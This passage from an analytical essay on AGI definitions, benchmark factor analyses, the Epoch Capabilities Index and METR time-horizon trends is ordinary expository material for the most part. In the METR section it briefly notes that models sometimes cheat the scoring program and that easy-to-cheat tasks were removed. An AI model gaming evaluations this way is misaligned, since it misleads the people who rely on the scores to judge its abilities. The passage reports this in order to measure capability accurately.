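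Even if they are right about the scale, some targets can still be fixed. A model that beats people at every ability on a list also beats them overall, however the abilities are weighted. The target in the first section's invented example, at least 90 points on each of four abilities, likewise needs no weights. Someone still has to write the list, and a longer list will tend to mean a later date, but a forecaster can publish it and stick to it. However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep some weaknesses for as long as its architecture differs from the brain's. If so, models could far surpass people on most abilities without ever meeting such a target.

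*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind claims that models are getting more intelligent. The first, generality, is that a system should do well on a wide range of tasks. The second, stability, is that some fixed set of tasks will continue to represent what matters. The third, realism, is that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. The paper keeps only generality, partly because a model that scores higher on the abstract puzzles of the ARC benchmark isn't always the one people prefer when they compare two models' answers.

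One definition of a model's generality is its average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q, the mix of tasks it faces. This definition doesn't require a hidden essence of intelligence, but the result depends on how much weight Q gives each task. The Legg–Hutter formula has the same structure, but weights tasks by their simplicity. Suppose a model scores 90% on coding and 30% on planning patients' care. If four-fifths of its work is coding, its average is 78%. If users then give it more care planning, so that coding falls to two-fifths of the work, the average drops to 54%, although the model is the same. That is fine for someone choosing a product today, but a forecaster who lets the mix change has no fixed endpoint unless they specify the future mix of tasks as well as the future models.

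Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue against using human ability as the measure of general intelligence. In their view, people are specialists in the skills that mattered for survival and can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program easily beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

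Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that human intelligence is specialized, but this matters less for forecasting than they suggest. It would make "general" a poor name for a system that matches human intelligence, but the system could still be a definite target. A forecaster can predict when a machine will beat Carlsen without deciding whether Carlsen is objectively good at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and reply that a wrong name can mislead a whole field about its goal. That is a reason for researchers to choose another goal. They propose AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important people do and can also fill gaps in human skills. Researchers could measure how fast such a system learns, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

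They also reject universal definitions as infeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. The theorem doesn't apply to the Legg–Hutter formula, because the formula gives simple environments more weight. Their simpler argument about limited resources still holds, since no machine anyone could build would do well in every computable environment.

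### Clear cases without a boundary

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, think that machines have general intelligence even though it has no sharp boundary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their February 2026 *Nature* commentary: "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries." A man with no hair is bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs separate a bald man from one who isn't. Similarly, they argue, humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

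They count current language models among the clear cases of general intelligence. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. They judged that frontier models had reached the first two. They also argued that nobody should require the third, or freedom from error, of a machine, since we don't require either of people.

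In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that an enormous look-up table could in principle give the right answer to every typed question without being intelligent. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a mind from behavior, but it matters much less to a forecaster who wants to know when machines will be able to do certain work, because the table could do the work too. An objection from another commenter, Daniel Story, is more relevant to forecasters. The commentary dismisses the demand for bodily skills as bias toward humans, but Story pointed out that the common definition of AGI it starts from, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, is already centered on humans.

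Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and his coauthors of redefining AGI. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, they say, and high scores on known tests don't establish that. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning and that AI's results on open mathematical problems mostly recombined known techniques. Genewein and colleagues can now list an AI-built proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, as well as the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. The objection still has some force for messy everyday settings, because these results don't show whether models are equally dependable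 there.

If AGI is a vague concept with clear cases, a forecast can at best give a period during which more and more people will agree that it has arrived. That period may have started some time ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, arguing that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so he considers even the early, clumsy models general. The AI researcher Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system should learn and reason better than people after reading far less, and that today's systems don't qualify.

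Agüera y Arcas's definition has already been met, so there is nothing left to forecast. On Bach's definition, the relevant trend is how much data a model needs to learn something, which most benchmark scores don't measure. Their dates differ because their definitions do, so better data on trends won't close the gap. Answers to expert surveys also vary with the definition in the question. Averaging dates across definitions isn't meaningful, because the dates refer to different events. A forecaster can instead give a separate date for each definition, or predict, for example, that some system will satisfy every definition in common use by 2050.

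### When it is fair to change the test

Because the definition of intelligence shifts, skeptics can be accused of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess, long a proxy for thinking, lost much of its importance after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges took the model for the human 73% of the time, but the result received little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine achieves it, so that they can keep seeing humans as special.

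Sometimes, though, a machine's success exposes a fault in the test. Deep Blue could do little outside games, which was new evidence about what chess measures and justified dropping chess as a test of general intelligence. Psychologists would say the test had low construct validity, meaning it didn't measure the ability people thought it measured.

*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, separates the two cases using an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe also adjusted their theory, by adding small circles to the planets' orbits, but the circles only explained existing observations. By this standard, a critic who changes the test should explain what the missing ability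 is and say in advance what would count as success.

The essay's example is the ARC series, created by the computer scientist François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The best models scored around 5% on the first version in 2019 and about 80% in late 2024. A second version tested harder combinations of rules. The third, released in March 2026, puts a model into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and leading models at first scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard rules and 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, said the result didn't prove AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

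That reply is fair if it leads to a fourth test, aimed at open-ended situations and with human scores for comparison. Such a test would meet Lakatos's standard, whereas repeating that games aren't the real world would not. There should also be evidence against the old test besides a machine having passed it, such as Deep Blue's failure outside chess. If the claim is about human-level ability, the new test should be one that ordinary people can pass, so it can't demand revolutionary discoveries.

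Companies can also make the target easier to reach. OpenAI's charter still defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the company's launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, its own test of such work across 44 occupations. A high GDPval score wouldn't have proved AGI, but it would have been more relevant than Brockman's remark that he thinks "we're there." According to The Decoder, OpenAI's leaders also plan to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" at that point, which would let them choose a definition that fits whatever they have built.

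Changing the test interrupts a trend line, even when the change is justified. Someone who predicted when models would master the first ARC test can still check that prediction against the record, but someone who equated mastering that test with AGI has to start a new trend line on the next test, where scores begin near zero. Chollet has said that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard can stay fixed while the tests change, but no single test measures how far AI is from meeting it.

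### Whether AGI would be a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, argued in 2025 that AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, which unmistakably exploded and changed the world at once. They think no particular level of AI capability stands out in that way, and that the effects of any new system depend on how hospitals, companies and governments adopt it, a process that took decades for electricity and computers.

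They make the same point about the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans at most valuable work. However capable AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which they won't. Whether AI meets the definition therefore depends on the world as well as the machine, and people can establish it only afterward. Definitions based on benchmarks avoid the wait, but they encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful.

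The Microsoft contract is a partial counterexample to their claim that a declaration of AGI would have no practical consequences. In late 2025, a declaration would have triggered a review by the expert panel, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would have ended if the panel had confirmed it. But this was only because the two companies had written AGI into their agreement. When Brockman welcomed the AGI era the following September, the payments no longer depended on AGI.

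A better reply is that using AI for AI research could matter before the rest of the economy adapts. A company that uses its models to develop the next ones doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change, because it is both the developer and the customer. If models could do most of that research, each generation might speed up the development of the next. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case as hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with capability, though they expect limits of some kind to slow it eventually. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop could run very fast, since computing power, cost and the need for real-world data would hold it back. They concede that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems to detect such a loop.

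They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this threshold, because AI could reach AGI while still being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself while still far from AGI. The reply therefore shows that some threshold might matter as soon as models cross it, but not that AGI is that threshold. This is still useful to forecasters, because a company can define and measure the share of AI research that models complete without human help. OpenAI's record of how often people stepped in to help its "research intern" is a rough attempt to do so.

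## Statistical studies of whether capability is one thing

The choice of tasks and weights matters less for a forecast if abilities rise and fall together. Psychologists have studied whether they do in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single "general intelligence," or g, behind all the scores. Researchers now apply methods derived from his to AI benchmark scores, and most find one dominant dimension.

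### How a table of scores yields a dimension

The table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Since benchmarks use different scales, researchers usually subtract the column's mean from each score and divide by the column's standard deviation. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1.

Principal component analysis looks for a set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model. (The squared weights must add up to 1, or bigger weights would always win.) This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, and r isn't negative, the first component's share of the total variance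 is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

When twelve benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variance in standardized scores. When benchmarks are unrelated, it explains 8% with twelve of them and 50% with two, so the percentage means little without the number of benchmarks.

Factor analysis with one factor assumes that each standardized score is λf + e, where f is the model's standing on a hidden factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it reflects the factor) and e is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. If the assumption is right, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, then check how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones. Principal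 component analysis doesn't separate shared variation from variation peculiar to one benchmark, so its share of "total variance" is a different figure from factor analysis's share of "common variance".

Either method can produce as many dimensions as there are benchmarks, but most of them are noise. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many to keep. They generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep only the dimensions larger than those found in the random tables.

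### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI assumes a single dimension from the outset. Its equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, which is the number Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is its slope, which sets how fast scores climb as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

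Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from benchmark results alone, without using release dates or computing power, so nothing in the equation makes the index rise over time.

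But the equation assumes that one number per model is enough. All the slopes are positive, so a model with a higher C_m has a higher expected score on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the one-number assumption is false and makes it for simplicity. The equation's prediction errors show where the assumption fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

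### How many dimensions researchers have found

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early studies with conflicting results. In 2023 Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo analyzed 29 language models and found three correlated factors, which they labeled comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The largest, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the common variance. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from a set of 3,862, leaving 591. They tried to group the tests by human-style abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fit the data acceptably. Their best solution had a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They described this factor as achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the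 ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The two studies used different models, tests and methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The *ADELE technical blog* cites their disagreement as a sign that the field lacks a broad enough set of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that covered most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

Recent studies mostly support one large dimension of capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

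Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks meant to represent paid work measure anything that academic tests don't. He fixed his hypotheses before the analysis. His data came from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where one operator tests every model the same way. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve of his benchmarks, and some of those were the same model at different reasoning settings. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, close to the 81% that the formula above gives for his average correlation of 0.79.

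Zhu tested the four economic benchmarks in two ways and got different answers. In the structural test, Zhu checked whether they formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. In the predictive test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but the 95% interval for the reduction in error excluded zero.

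Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different thresholds. A second dimension counted as a factor only if it explained more variance than 1.57 benchmarks' worth, the level that random tables of that size can reach. It explained only 0.91. The prediction test required only a reliable improvement, which could be small. Predictions improved with linear methods, which fitted best, but got worse with methods that use decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks. The result is therefore better evidence that one number leaves something out than that economic work is a separate ability.

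### What lies beneath the first dimension

Exploratory methods like these derive a structure from the data. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, instead specified six rival structures and tested how well each explained more than 4,000 openly available models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a bifactor structure, in which every answer depends on one general factor and one factor specific to the benchmark.

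To check for overfitting, the researchers measured how well each structure separated right answers from wrong ones in data not used for fitting, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The bifactor structure reached 0.95 and a single factor reached 0.90. A structure that treated the benchmarks as six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95, but it explained the correlations among questions less well. None of the six structures fully explained those correlations. Some still fitted well after the researchers shuffled questions between benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which of its questions belong together.

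The specific factors can also move in opposite directions. Hardy and colleagues found that tuning models to follow instructions was associated with a higher factor for instruction following but a lower one for MuSR, a test of loosely structured reasoning. Rankings also depended on the measure used, especially at the very top, where forecasters' interest is greatest. When models were ranked by the general factor instead of the leaderboard score, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did.

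Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half of the variance, a smaller share than in the other studies, which covered a narrower range of benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from similar entries, which could affect the result. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models score high on it if they do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic had built with a focus on agentic coding, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The statistical evidence for the component is weak, but its match with Anthropic's known priorities makes it more believable.

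*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that models are becoming more specialized as they improve. It splits model releases into four periods and runs a separate principal component analysis of four benchmarks for each period.

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
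| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The drop coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But as Krakauer acknowledges, the last period has only four models, which is too few to establish a second factor. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. When he instead added models to a single pool one at a time, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

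The share can also fall without any specialization. Suppose two test scores are each the sum of the same general ability and an unrelated part with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 4 across the models, the tests correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. If the models are more alike, so that this variance is only 1, the correlation is 0.5. Later models that all score near the maximum on older benchmarks are alike in this way. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own correlations depend on how wide a range of models was tested on each benchmark.

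Krakauer also reports that after he removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven of the ten were negative. That average is almost entirely a mathematical consequence of removing the component. Removing a component that weights five benchmarks about equally forces the remainders to add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and doctoral-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and short programming problems (0.53), while school arithmetic and doctoral-level science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

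### Correlation and construct validity

A dominant general factor is a problem for the claim that a benchmark measures a particular ability. Kearns explains that construct validity requires tests of the same ability to agree with one another (convergent validity) and to agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, its scores are not evidence that it measures mathematics in particular.

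AI benchmarks meet the first requirement much better than the second. In Zhu's data, the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Zhu also cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that nearly half had no evidence of construct validity.

A benchmark that fails the second requirement can still be useful. A mathematics test can consist of real mathematics and still rank today's models in the same order as a history quiz, if the companies that do well on one also do well on the other. But we can't tell from a rise in the score alone whether models improved at mathematics in particular or at everything.

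### What could produce a general factor

Krakauer separates g as a statistical summary from g as a cause. The summary is the first component, which can be calculated without any theory of minds. The causal claim is that a single capacity in the models raises all of the scores. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the summary can exist without the cause. Suppose models have no general ability, only 100 small, unrelated skills that vary equally from model to model, and each test adds up a random 80 of them. Two tests will share 64 skills on average, so they will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8, which is almost exactly the average correlation in Zhu's table.

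For AI models, size is an obvious shared cause of performance on different tasks. Kearns analyzed 19 sets of tasks from a large public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, accounted for about half of the variation in this factor (R² = 0.47). Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

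Kearns then added model size to the analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the flattening of scores near the maximum. The dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the common variance. He takes this as a sign that the single factor had largely been a stand-in for size. However, rescaling the scores without adding size produced nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling may have caused most of it. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling made the first factor more dominant. The general factor's share of the variance evidently depends partly on how researchers scale the scores.

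Release date could also explain the general factor, because newer models usually have more computing power, better data and better training methods all at once. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each of five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and his first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all. A large shared dimension remained in both cases, so release date doesn't fully explain the general factor. Models released at the same time still differ in size and budget, and they learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

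Developers could also create a general factor by working on every ability at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a company that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, and companies do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

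The two worlds would support different forecasts. In the deep world, progress should extend to abilities that nobody is working on. In the contingent world, scores in a field keep rising only while companies keep paying for new training data in it, so a forecaster would have to predict spending in each field. Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent world, because Claude's strength at agentic coding didn't make it exceptional at advanced mathematics, and because developers buy so much specialized data. It calls the first reason weak evidence. A better test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, but outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

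### Why the factor may not fit people

A factor describes how the members of one population differ. Among people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. The larger shares for AI don't mean that models are more "generally intelligent" than humans, because the share describes a group, not any single member of it. A group containing some models that are bad at everything and some that are mediocre at everything would have a very large general factor.

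Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models, most of them released in 2025, and gave the same tests to small groups of volunteers. On written pattern puzzles with multiple-choice answers, GPT-5 got 54% right, against 43% for people. In a search game that requires keeping track of which boxes are empty, GPT-5 scored 0.63 on an image-only version, while people averaged at least 0.84 on every version. The ECI equation can't fit both results, because whichever had the higher C_m, GPT-5 or people, would have to score higher on both tests.

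Models and people also made different kinds of errors. People did worse in the search game when they had to remember their earlier moves, whereas models were given the full list of moves and still had trouble using it. For eight of the ten models, the pattern of easy and hard conditions had little or no relation to the human pattern, or was the reverse of it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as one person matches another.

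The models' average score on the three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which is some evidence that the general factor extends beyond the usual tests. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09), even though psychologists regard these pattern puzzles as a classic measure of human reasoning. Ten models are too few to establish whether the AI factor is the same as the human one, but this result does not support treating them as the same.

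### Why the factor has no endpoint

Krakauer converts the first component into a score from 0 to 100. The worst of the 19 models in his sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, gets 0, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, gets 100. If he added this year's releases, another model would score 100, so the number isn't an upper limit on capability. The ECI has no upper limit either.

The dimension also cannot detect an ability that no model has improved. In the first section's invented example, coding and mathematics improved, but learning from experience and judgment stayed flat. The flat scores have no variance, so they drop out of the analysis. The other two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so the first component holds 100% of the variance. If the flat abilities had instead risen by one point a year, standardizing would have stretched those small gains to the same size as the large ones,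 and the first component would still hold more than 99%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that all four abilities were advancing together.

Krakauer suggests that if models were approaching AGI, a single component should come to dominate their scores, and he takes its falling share as a sign that they are moving in another direction. The statistic can't support that conclusion. If every company built a system that matched people at everything, the systems would hardly differ, and any small differences left might have no common dimension.

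### What a forecaster can do with it anyway

A dimension can be useful for prediction even if it has no known cause or endpoint. Zhu's plain average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores left out of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its capability scores with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A relationship fitted on about 60% of the models explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among the rest. When the same test was run on each of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median share explained was 62%. Capability and time horizons have both risen with release date, so some of the match was to be expected.

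Researchers can also use weaker models' results to predict those of stronger ones, which is closer to what forecasters need. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ruan and colleagues reduced seven benchmarks to three components and used weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would do on other, more complex tasks. Their predictions were more accurate than forecasts based on computing power or parameter counts. Kearns improved on the method by building model size into the factors, which is a reason to consider causes even when the only goal is prediction.

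A forecaster can use the ECI equation to convert a benchmark score into a target capability level. Solving it for an 80% score gives C_m = D_b + 1.39/α_b, which is about 152 for ARC-AGI and 163 for WeirdML, although the index defines the two as equally difficult. The forecaster can then estimate when models will reach 152. The same method would work for a job such as preparing accounts, if someone scored enough models on samples of that work to estimate its difficulty and slope. Nobody has done this for general intelligence, which would require first choosing the tasks.

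## Trend lines across model releases

Forecasters get most of their long trend lines from two measures, the ECI and the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its unit is the time a task takes skilled people, which is easier to picture than an index value.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks come from the same three fields, require no background knowledge of a project, and have results that a computer can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of everyone who succeeded. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task's length is four hours,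 and a third person who gives up doesn't change it. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task for faults.

METR then gives the tasks to a model through a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and lets the model act over many steps. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the model gets six separate runs at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length:

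P(t) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI equation. β sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the curve fell to 80% at 27 minutes and to 50% at 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer time is almost 11 times the shorter one, or 3.4 doublings, which makes β about 0.41. The curve gives the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task, so its success rate fell quite slowly as tasks got longer.

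A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to be how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

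### How the doubling time got shorter

METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time human experts needed to complete a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. From 2019 to early 2025, the length of tasks that leading models could complete, measured by the time experts needed, doubled about every seven months, which is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR added that it was unclear how these gains corresponded to real-world impact, since models at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly simple office work.

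METR released version 1.1 in January 2026. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that took people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also removed or repaired tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and compared the doubling times. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Models released | Original version | Version 1.1 |
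|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time didn't change in version 1.1, though METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The doubling time for 2023 onward fell by a fifth, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5, released 29 months later, rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between them therefore grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, or from one every 6.2 months to one every 4.9, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so that version 1.1 measures a slightly different trend.

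The choice of starting date matters even more than the choice of version. A tenfold increase in the time horizon takes 3.3 doublings, which is about 21 months at 196 days per doubling but less than ten months at 89 days. Forecasters who use the faster rate assume that whatever changed around 2024 will last, while those who use the slower rate assume that the recent pace is a temporary departure from the long-run trend.

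### Running out of difficult tasks

METR can locate the point of 50% success only if it has tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and that month METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

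The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. But the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the version 1.1 rate for models since 2023. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy." Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes under version 1.1. At the trend rate, the horizon should have reached about 8 hours in that time, which is well within the interval for Opus 4.6. The jump to 12 hours was therefore weak evidence that progress had sped up.

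In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The task suite was close to saturation at the 50% level. METR also doesn't promise to test every important model, and its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon.

METR's researchers updated the evaluation on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also considered abilities that matter for automating AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models were weaker at work that required judgment. The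 reported doubling time is about 3.6 months. This supports a much faster pace than the original seven months but doesn't by itself indicate a further acceleration, because Version 1.1 gave 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024.

### Which errors change the slope

METR's analysis treats the human times as exact, so its confidence intervals can miss errors in them. Nine days after the update, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every case.

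This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by 2.3 shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. It would still move a forecast by about five months at the version 1.1 rate, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR's most skilled people did the hardest tasks, for example, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated. ErnestScribbler couldn't check for this and asked METR for the data.

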